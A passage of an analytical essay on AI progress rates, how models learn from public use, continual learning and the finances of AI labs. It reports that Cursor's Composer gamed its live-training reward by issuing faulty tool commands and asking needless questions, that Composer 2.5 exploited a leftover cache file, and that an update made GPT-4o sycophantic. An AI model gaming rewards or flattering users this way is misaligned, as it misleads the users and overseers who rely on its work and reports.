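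This creates a problem for a small laboratory with a secret idea. If the idea works like the transformer, the laboratory could discover it cheaply but would need a lot of money to benefit fully from it. The laboratory might also fail to recognize the idea's value, since a method that will be far better at large scale can look only slightly better, or worse, in a small experiment. Byrnes's scenario avoids the problem by assuming that the new method, unlike the transformer, needs little computation even to become superintelligent.

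### The jump of 2024

Loss and efficiency are some distance from what people want to know, which is how much more a system can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to measure that over several years. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Epoch AI needs so many because any one test eventually becomes too easy to tell new models apart. The index gives every model an ability and every benchmark a difficulty, and fits them so that

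expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (ability − difficulty)))

where s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability.

The best score on the index rose by about 4 points in the 15 months after GPT-4 came out in March 2023. It rose by about 13 in the next six months, as the first reasoning models arrived, and has since risen by 14 or 15 points a year.

Whether those six months contain a leap depends on which pace counts as normal. At the earlier pace of about 3 points a year, the record would have risen by less than 2 points, so the extra 11 amount to around three and a half years of progress. At the later pace, it would have risen by about 7 points, so the extra 5 or 6 amount to less than five months of progress. The earlier pace is probably too low a standard, because it is measured from GPT-4, which was so far ahead of its rivals that they needed about a year to catch up, so the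 record was bound to rise slowly at first.

Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to such data and tested how well each predicted scores left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A jump combined with faster improvement therefore fits these three measures better than one steady trend does.

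Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index began growing about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, five months before the public could use o1. That date may be off by a few months, because few models set records and their scores are uncertain. For example, Gemini 3 Pro, which Google released in November 2025, scored 154, with a range from about 151.5 to 158.4. That range is wider than the rise in the best score in the 15 months after GPT-4.

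Some of the jump could also be an artifact of the scale. If s is 1, a rise in score from 50 to 73 per cent counts as one unit of ability, and so does a rise from 73 to 88 per cent, but these may not be equal improvements in any deeper sense. Reasoning models are especially good at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so a set of benchmarks with many such problems would exaggerate their general improvement.

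A second measure also shows an acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Progress on this measure sped up by about 40 per cent in October 2024. But METR's tasks also have answers that are easy to check, so this measure adds less support than a more independent one would. Reasoning models probably did produce a real jump, but its size outside the fields they suit best is very hard to estimate.

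The choice of models can also make a change in the rate of progress look like a single jump. METR reported in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could support a different account, in which a model called Mythos was a single step up and the pace otherwise stayed the same. He thinks that account no longer works once METR's figures for unreleased models are included.

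### OpenAI's base models

In November 2026, OpenAI published loss figures for 13 of its base models, which have been pretrained but have not gone through later stages of training. It tested them on code from its own software that it had kept out of their training. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91, and a later model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76. Perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave a model just as uncertain, fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to about 2.1 for the later model.

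*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is about seven times as fast. Going from GPT-4's score to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the first rate and one year at the second.

The first line is misleading because most of the fall came at the start. GPT-4 was about 0.08 better than GPT-3.5, which is more than three and a half years of progress at the fitted rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, differed little from it. He infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from reasoning models and other training after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger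 model that scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5.

OpenAI did not build GPT-5 on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this was mainly because the training that follows pretraining needs a lot of testing, which takes longer on a large model, and OpenAI was in a hurry. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since 2023. So OpenAI put its effort into training a smaller model further. If Epoch is right, competition for customers helps explain both the flat stretch in pretraining and the rapid gains elsewhere.

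Pachocki attributes the acceleration of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computers, and only a smaller part to AI systems helping with the work. That does not settle whether the improvement was incremental. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would still like to see the same results plotted against training computation, because a chart of results by date can't show whether they came from a better method or more computation. He also expects some of the gains to come from fairly dull decisions, such as how much code to include in the training data. Since OpenAI tests its models on code, training on more of it could lower the loss without making a model much better at anything else.

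The flat stretch may hide some real progress. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. Suppose a file has 1,000 tokens under the old system and a model's average loss is 0.9 per token, for a total of 900. If the new system divides the same file into 900 tokens, an equally good model has an average loss of 1.0 and looks worse. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless a similar change had the opposite effect. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the whole curve may be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of code to test on and that the steep part covers just nine months.

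Even a perfectly accurate series would leave the size of the step unclear, because nobody knows how low the loss can go. Write E for that floor. In experiments on ordinary text, the removable part of the loss falls roughly in proportion to C^−0.1, so the effective computation needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 grows by a factor of

((0.91 − E) / (0.76 − E))^10

This is about 6 if E is 0, about 95 if E is 0.5, and about 745 if E is 0.6. These numbers are only illustrations, because the exponent may be different for OpenAI's models and data. But depending on E, the same fall on the chart could equal less than two years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, or more than six years.

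A small change in loss can also produce a large change in what a model can do. If a proof has 100 steps and every step has to be right, a model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time will complete about one such proof in 170. At 99 per cent it completes more than a third, and at 99.9 per cent about 90 per cent. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss, and he expects more surprises at a loss of around 0.7.

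OpenAI's series and Epoch's index also accelerate at different times. Between 2023 and 2025, the index rose rapidly while the base models hardly improved, because reasoning before an answer does not lower pretraining loss. In 2026, the base models improved seven times as fast, while the index for public models kept rising at about its previous rate. Credible measures therefore support both the case for steady progress and the case for sudden leaps.

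### Sudden jumps in other technologies

The research group AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps in a much wider range of technologies and in 2020 published results for 37 trends, including building height, the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier pace. Ten events clearly produced jumps of more than a hundred years. They included the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858, the first nuclear weapons in 1945 and a new superconductor in 1987.

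Very large jumps happen, but these figures can't show how common they are. AI Impacts picked many of its trends because someone had suggested they contained a jump, so a random sample would presumably have contained fewer jumps.

It also examined AlexNet, which many people regard as the great leap of modern AI, and found that it did not amount to even ten years of progress at the earlier pace. The winning error rate in the ImageNet competition fell from 28.2 per cent in 2010 to 25.8 per cent in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points. AlexNet then cut it to 15.3 per cent, equal to a little over four years of progress at that pace. The pace is very uncertain because it is based on only two earlier competitions.

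AI Impacts' threshold of a hundred years of progress works well for ships and bridges, but AI improves too fast for any discovery to meet it. At Ho and colleagues' rate, a hundred years of progress would halve the compute needed for training 150 times, an improvement of about 10⁴⁵ times. A method that made training a million times more efficient overnight would count as a jump of only 13 years, yet it would let a small laboratory train models that now require the largest data centers in the world. A laboratory could therefore surprise the whole field with a discovery that falls far short of the threshold.

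Nuclear weapons are the most instructive of the ten cases. They were several thousand years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but may not have been ahead in energy per dollar, because the first ones were so expensive. No one could have predicted either result from any amount of data on chemical explosives, because nuclear weapons released energy in a different way.

Forecasts from AI trends have the same limitation, because they account for future discoveries only if those discoveries resemble past ones in size and frequency. Byrnes's imagined system, which learns from experience instead of imitating text, would not appear on OpenAI's chart while it was still learning to play simple games. If someone tested it on predicting code then, it would probably score worse than GPT-3.5.

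## What models learn from public use

Charts of loss and benchmark scores can't separate what a model gained from its users from what it gained from larger computers. OpenAI's claim that public use makes systems better is easier to judge if ability and usefulness are considered separately. A model's ability is what it can do at all, given a carefully written prompt and several attempts. Its usefulness is how often somebody who types an ordinary request gets what they wanted. A model can become much more useful while its ability stays the same. Apart from bringing in money, releasing products brings AGI closer only if public use also raises ability.

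### Four kinds of feedback

Developers can learn from users' requests what to train models on, and without those requests they tend to look elsewhere for ideas. Sutskever told Patel that researchers often take ideas for training tasks from benchmarks, probably without meaning to, because they want good scores on release day. He thinks this may help explain why models do much better on tests than at work, where a model may fix one bug by introducing a second, then fix the second by bringing back the first. Real requests would be a better guide, but they don't have to come from the public. Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, built its main benchmark from requests by its own engineers and researchers.

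Users' choices can also serve as a reward. Someone who accepts a suggestion, deletes it or clicks a thumbs-down button has rated the model's output, usually without being paid.

When a model fails in public use, its developer can turn the failure into a test and try to fix it. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the Copilot feature that suggests a programmer's next edit, and some of the changes are meant to fix problems that programmers have reported. Staff at GitHub and Microsoft try the candidates in their daily work, and the most promising ones then handle a small share of live requests.

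Finally, a developer can store the work that people do with a model and train the next one on it. Cursor and SpaceX's AI unit jointly trained Grok 4.5 on data that included trillions of tokens recorded while programmers worked with AI agents. (SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed its product Grok Build at the end of November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).) Most code on the web is finished, whereas these records also contain failed attempts and corrections. Of the four kinds of feedback, this one seems the most likely to raise ability, but Grok 4.5 also learned from a lot of other data, so we can't tell from its performance how much the records contributed.

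### InstructGPT

GPT-3 could continue almost any text, but it often failed to do what a customer asked. If someone asked it to explain gravity to a child, it might continue with a list of similar requests, because such requests often appear in lists on the web. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

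Most of the prompts came from customers who had tried an earlier version in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models. A notice told them that OpenAI might train on what they typed. The team used nothing from the applications that customers had built on its models, kept at most 200 prompts from each user, and filtered out personal details. Training then had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
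2. Contractors ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. The model answered about 31,000 more prompts, all from customers, and reinforcement learning made the answers that the reward model scored highly more likely.

A team of 40 contractors judged the model's answers to questions from customers. For the first version, the contractors also had to write the questions, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions. OpenAI therefore needed a model that could follow instructions before it could collect many instructions from customers, which is a modest argument for releasing systems one after another.

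The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent if GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of how to follow instructions. Some of the apparent improvement was therefore ability that GPT-3 already had and a better prompt could bring out.

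On several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, the first versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage of training. InstructGPT did improve on GPT-3 in one way beyond style. When an answer was supposed to rely only on text the customer had supplied, it made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But it would be hard to argue that the small model had more ability than one over a hundred times its size. People preferred it because it was more useful.

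The customers' prompts mattered because researchers had been training models for the wrong tasks. The team also tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of academic language tasks, and compared these versions and InstructGPT with the same baseline. InstructGPT's output was preferred in 73 per cent of comparisons, the FLAN version's in 30 per cent and the T0 version's in 27 per cent. About 46 per cent of customers' prompts asked the model to generate text such as a story, and fewer than 4 per cent asked it to classify something, a common academic task. A laboratory without customers could easily have missed this difference, but it could have corrected the mistake with a survey or a few hundred volunteers.

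Developers have since changed who does the judging. By 2025, OpenAI was combining many rewards for answers that were correct, helpful and safe, that followed the company's written rules for its models, or that users liked. DeepSeek largely replaced the contractors with a model. To train R1 to be helpful, it had its earlier model V3 compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled so that it would not favor the first one, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear difference between the two answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the questions came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share them. Cursor instead let its customers do the judging.

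### Cursor's live training

Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. In September 2025 it was handling more than 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trained the model on programmers' responses to its suggestions.

Suppose Cursor wants to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25 per cent chance of accepting it. It can set the reward at 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

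0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 0.25, so a model that maximizes its reward will make no suggestion when p is lower. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length.

Training then changes the model's weights in the direction of

average of [R × ∇ log π(a | s)]

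where π(a | s) is the probability that the model gave to action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and ∇ is the slope with respect to the weights. Actions that earned a positive reward become more likely and those that earned a negative one become less likely. The formula is exact only if the suggestions came from the version of the model that is being trained. After each update Cursor therefore has to send the new version to users and collect fresh responses, which took between an hour and a half and two hours.

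By Cursor's own figures, the resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a rate 28 per cent higher. Multiplying the two gives a better idea of what the model had learned:

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

If the 28 per cent is relative to the old rate, people accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of programming. If they had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions and rejected 70, they would now accept about 30 and reject 49. Almost all of the gain came from interrupting people less often. That makes a better product, but it's weak evidence that the model had become better at programming.

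By March 2026, Cursor was using live training for Composer, an agent that carries out longer programming tasks. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, the company collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, tests the result and releases it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, compares versions in live use. Code written by the improved version was 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the customer's project, and customers were 3.13 per cent less likely to send a dissatisfied reply. These figures are the company's own and come without margins of error.

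Live training also gave the model chances to earn reward without doing the work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer issued a faulty command to one of its tools, so Composer learned to avoid the penalty for failing by issuing faulty commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since the reward did not penalize code it had not written. Without Cursor's intervention, the number of edits would have fallen steeply. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because customers will object. But Cursor discovered the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, which suggests that complaints alone may not be enough to expose cheating.

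Few companies have had better access to live feedback than Cursor, but when it announced its partnership with SpaceX, it attributed its models' gains to computing power. It said that scaling up reinforcement learning more than twentyfold for Composer 1.5 and adding further pretraining for Composer 2 had each made the model meaningfully more capable. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training the next version, released in May 2026, on 25 times as many artificial tasks as before. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to rebuild it so that the program passes its original tests. Composer 2.5 was built on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI had released for anyone to download. Users helped Cursor make its agents more pleasant and reliable, but much of the models' ability seems to have come from Moonshot's pretraining and from tasks that needed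 no users.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that flattered people and went along with their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this partly to a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this reward and other changes together weakened its main reward, which had limited flattery.

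A small example shows how this could happen even though each change had looked beneficial by itself. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the flattering answer wins when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

which is true for any w above 0.5. Raising w from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the candid answer ahead, so a test of that change alone would show nothing wrong. A few more changes of the same size would make flattery the winning strategy. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real weights.)

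Before its release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery, even though staff had been discussing that risk for some time. Users in a small trial also seemed to like it. The trial could hardly have caught the problem, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the new reward. A fault that users enjoy will improve both the reward in training and the results of the trial.

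Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because trial users had responded well. By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It has since said that concerns about a model's behavior can block a release even when the measurements look good, and it has added tests for flattery.

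Public use therefore helped cause the fault, exposed it within days, and led to a new test. But the expert testers had nearly found the fault without the public, and OpenAI might have caught it by giving their doubts more weight.

The timing of feedback also matters. A user can rate an answer before finding out whether the advice was any good. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Cursor's measure of whether code stays in a project is less affected by this problem, because a programmer who accepted bad code may delete it later. Many chatbot requests have no equivalent measure.

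### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded R1, without relying on human judgment. It started with a pretrained base model, skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate good answers, and gave it problems in mathematics, programming and logic. A simple program rewarded the model based on whether its final answers in mathematics matched the known ones and how its code performed on a set of tests. The program also rewarded the model for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began, but nobody graded the reasoning itself.

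For each question, R1-Zero made 16 attempts. The training method then scored each attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, leaving aside the reward for format. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model has no difference to learn from, so the problems have to be hard but not too hard. This is one reason Cursor kept creating harder tasks for Composer 2.5 as it improved.

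DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts. The model also began writing much longer solutions and checking its own steps, although DeepSeek had not shown it how.

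This gain is far larger than any Cursor reported from live use, but some of it may be reliability rather than new ability. An average of 15.6 per cent could mean that the base model always solved about one problem in six, or that it solved every problem about one time in six. In April 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several models before and after this kind of training. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more problems. DeepSeek itself wrote that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning.

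R1-Zero also relied partly on the public. People wrote the text that its base model learned from, and DeepSeek noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Public use of ChatGPT may therefore have contributed to a competitor's training data.

R1-Zero was also awkward to use. It mixed English and Chinese in the same solution, and its reasoning was hard to read. DeepSeek built R1 by adding examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and rewards based on preferences. The language reward slightly lowered performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer text they can read. Scores from different stages of training show how usefulness and ability can change separately:

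| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before its last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (2024 contest) | 77.9% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Competition programming (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Preferred answers to general requests (ArenaHard) | 53.6% | 75.6% | 92.3% |

Between R1-Zero and R1, the score on ArenaHard, a test of general requests, rose by nearly 39 points, while the mathematics score rose by 2 and the science score fell by 4. Programming improved more than either subject, probably because the last training stage still included automatically checked rewards. The ArenaHard rise may overstate the improvement for real people, since a language model grades the test and DeepSeek had used the test's prompt format to create its preference data.

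### Where automatic checking runs out

A program can check a number or run some code, but it can't tell whether an essay is any good. A developer can ask another model to judge the essay, but the model in training may then learn to write answers that score higher without being better. DeepSeek saw this happen and used preference rewards in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. Models can also find loopholes in checkable tasks. While rebuilding a deleted feature, Composer 2.5 found a leftover cache file and used it to work out part of the code that Cursor had removed.

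Slow tests also limit how much models can learn, because a task that takes a month yields one score a month. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because each attempt took too long to evaluate, and R1 was not much better at it than V3.

People are also hard to simulate. A developer can reproduce a programmer's computer almost perfectly, but can't do the same for the programmer, who may give vague instructions or change the plan halfway through. Jackson and colleagues give this as the main reason for training on live use. Public use is therefore most valuable for tasks whose success depends on what the user wanted, which are the hardest to check automatically. But the GPT-4o case shows that users can be poor judges of those tasks.

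### Learning after release

In all these cases, a developer collects feedback, trains a new version and releases it. Sutskever imagines a system that would instead finish learning on the job, so deployment would be part of its training.

Cursor Tab is a limited version of this, since its weights change several times a day from use. But all its users share one model, which mostly learns when to offer a suggestion. Live training also takes a lot of data. One cycle of Composer's training uses billions of tokens, many times the number of words a teenager has heard. The comparison is rough because many of those tokens are code that the agent read or wrote, but the gap is still wide. Sutskever's system would have to learn a job from about as much practice as a person gets.

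It would also have to learn one job without losing another. Suppose a network has a single weight, w, and its errors on two tasks are

E₁ = (w − 1)² and E₂ = (w + 1)²

Training on the first task moves w to 1, where E₁ is 0. Training on the second then moves w to −1, where E₂ is 0 but E₁ has risen to 4. Researchers have known since the 1980s that neural networks can lose old skills this way, and they call it catastrophic forgetting. A network with billions of weights usually has room for both skills, but training on the second task alone doesn't preserve the first. Developers normally avoid the problem by mixing old and new data, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT, but that gets expensive if the system learns something new every day.

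Recent research has made forgetting less severe. In September 2025, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues at MIT found that reinforcement learning preserves old skills much better than imitation does, even when both methods do equally well on the new task. It tends to find a solution close to what the model already does, so it disturbs less. In January 2026, Shenfeld and another group of colleagues published a method called self-distillation fine-tuning. The model first sees a demonstration in its prompt, which temporarily improves its answers. Training then moves

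p(next token | question) towards p(next token | question and demonstration)

so that the model answers in the improved way without the demonstration. In their experiments, a single model learned several skills one after another, with far less forgetting than ordinary imitation caused.

Cursor used a similar method in Composer 2.5. When the model tried to use a tool that did not exist, Cursor inserted a hint at that point listing the available tools, then trained the model to respond as though it had seen the hint. The model then keeps the lesson without needing the hint, which is much of what continual learning requires. But Cursor applied the method during training, to faults it had chosen to correct. To learn a job after release, a model would have to work out which of its customers' statements to learn from, and some customers would be wrong.

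Learning from public use would also mean learning customers' secrets. A system that learns an accountant's job will inevitably learn about the accountant's clients. Before SpaceX's AI unit launched an assistant called Grok Bot in August 2026, engineers at Cursor found a potential problem and investigated whether confidential data had reached SpaceX for training, according to The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training*. The investigation does not by itself establish that it had. A developer could give every customer a separate copy and keep what each copy learns private, but it would then lose much of the pooled learning that Patel described.

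Safety reviews would be harder too, because the system that passed a review would soon have changed. OpenAI took about two days to recognize that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering. A company that released a new version every five hours would have released nine more by then. Cursor runs automatic tests on every version, but OpenAI's automatic tests missed the flattery.

Deployment of this kind could be private. Sutskever's system would need work to do and someone to correct its mistakes, and a laboratory could get both from a few dozen companies under contract. Those companies would supply the experience a fast learner needs to do the job of an accountant or a doctor. The laboratory's own staff could supply the experience needed for the job of AI researcher.

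## Companies with products and laboratories without them

A laboratory that trains its system in private still has to pay for computers and researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic now get much of that money from customers, while SSI and a few others depend on investors. The two kinds of organization have been pursuing much the same goal at the same time, which makes them a sort of uncontrolled experiment.

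So far, the companies with products are far ahead in everything outsiders can test. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* listed the newest models as Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. The list covers only released models, so a laboratory that releases nothing could not appear in it.

### What confounds the comparison

OpenAI was founded in December 2015 and SSI in June 2024. When OpenAI was 29 months old, the age SSI reached in November 2026, it had not yet published the first GPT model. SSI looks slower compared with Anthropic, which started in early 2021, launched its first product, Claude, in March 2023, and had released a second version by about SSI's present age. But Anthropic's founders had worked on GPT-3 and were improving a method they already knew, while SSI is looking for a different one.

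The researchers also chose where to work. Those who think scaling is enough have good reason to stay at the companies with the most computers, and those who think an idea is missing have good reason to leave. The founders of the new laboratories are unusually accomplished, so if one of these laboratories succeeds, its success may owe more to the founder than to the lack of a product. The large companies can also hire people away from the new laboratories. Meta tried to acquire SSI in 2025, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder Daniel Gross. Sutskever told Patel that nobody else left SSI for Meta.

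The groups are less independent than they look because they share published knowledge. All of these laboratories can start from the transformer and the scaling laws, which others paid to discover. Epoch AI points out that if most of a developer's spending goes to finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could get the same results for a fraction of the cost.

Even without these problems, two and a half years would be a short trial. Suppose that a laboratory has a 10 per cent chance each year of finding the idea it wants. After 29 months, the chance that it has found nothing is

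0.9^(29/12) ≈ 78 per cent

With a 30 per cent chance each year, it would be about 42 per cent. SSI's silence therefore raises the odds of the lower figure over the higher one, but by less than a factor of two. Sutskever told Patel that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away, which means late 2030 at the earliest.

The remaining confounder is money, and there is now much better evidence about it than there was a year ago.

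### How Anthropic pays for its research

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. American rules require a company of its kind to have its full-year accounts audited before it lists, but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year. The full-year figures should therefore be audited, but the part-year figures for 2026 probably are not.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss | Audited? |
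|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $0.55 billion | Yes |
| 2024 | $386 million | $2.98 billion | Yes |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | $8.06 billion | Yes |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | $0.69 billion | Probably not |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | $0.57 billion | Probably not |

The first four rows come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The third-quarter revenue is from Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026), and the loss for that quarter is derived from the nine-month loss of $1.26 billion that Sacra reports. Anthropic's net losses are much larger, at over $80 billion for the first half of 2026, but nearly all of that is an accounting charge. The charge arose because investors held notes that they could exchange for shares, and the notes became more valuable as Anthropic did.

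The source of Anthropic's research money changed within a year. In the first half of 2025, the company took in $1.16 billion and had about 2 per cent of it, or roughly $23 million, left after the costs of serving customers, partner fees and marketing. Training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude took at least $1.2 billion of computing, so investors paid for nearly all of it. A year later, Anthropic had 66 per cent of a much larger revenue left, or about $10.7 billion, and spent at least $5.9 billion on the same kinds of computing. Revenue from customers could now cover that computing and leave billions for salaries. These figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), which estimated the split because Anthropic doesn't publish one.

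Before customers could pay for the research, their growing numbers helped persuade investors to fund it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes the company as saying it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026. It still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent only about $9.4 billion more than it had earned. Its revenue since 2023 came to $21.3 billion, so on this rough count customers had provided more than two-thirds of the money Anthropic had spent.

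Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that about $79.4 billion went to Anthropic, and technology companies including Google and Nvidia invested another $26 billion privately. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). By comparison, The Economist's 29 neolabs had raised $23 billion between them, according to Singh.

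OpenAI's finances are harder to see because it publishes no audited accounts. It has put off its own listing until 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026). In January 2026 its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that annualized revenue had grown from $2 billion in 2023 to $6 billion in 2024 and over $20 billion in 2025. Over the same period its computing capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts to about 1.9. Revenue and computing capacity both grew roughly tenfold in two years, as one would expect if revenue paid for more computing and more computing brought in more revenue. But Friar's figures can't show which came first. Later press reports, citing unnamed people, give higher revenue figures.

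Anthropic has agreed to buy or rent roughly $800 billion of computing power, according to a tally by Tom's Hardware. The five largest agreements would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the computers arrive, more than twice Anthropic's annual revenue at its second-quarter pace, and the company can't cancel most of the agreements. So it would find it very hard to stop selling for five years while it looked for a better way for machines to learn. Its founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so impatient shareholders can't simply overrule them, but customers can still leave.

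### What OpenAI spent its computing on in 2024

Most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. According to press reports that Epoch AI collected, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, and recorded another $1 billion for research computing whose cost it was spreading over several years. From these reports, Epoch estimated that about $5 billion went to research and development. Only about $500 million of that paid for the final training runs of models OpenAI released, such as GPT-4.5. The other $4.5 billion went to testing ideas at different scales, generating artificial training data, and basic research.

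Of about $6.8 billion, about two-thirds went to experiments and other research, just over a quarter to serving users, and about 7 per cent to final training runs. These shares are approximate because the figures are unaudited and Epoch counted final runs over a slightly different twelve months, but even a large error would leave experiments well ahead.

The pattern extends beyond OpenAI. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish detailed accounts when they listed their shares in January 2026, and Epoch AI took the companies' figures from those accounts.

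| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Serving as a share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At least $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | At most 44% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least $5.9 billion | $2.4 billion | At most 27% |

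The two Anthropic rows leave out free use of Claude. Adding it would bring serving to about a third of the total in 2026. The rows also count Anthropic's own use of Claude as research, although some of it is surely ordinary office work.

### Sutskever's arithmetic

SSI had raised $3 billion when Patel asked how it could keep up. Sutskever replied that other companies had raised far more but used much of their computing to serve users. They also needed many engineers and salespeople, and their researchers spent time on product features. After subtracting all that, he said, the difference in what was left for research was a lot smaller.

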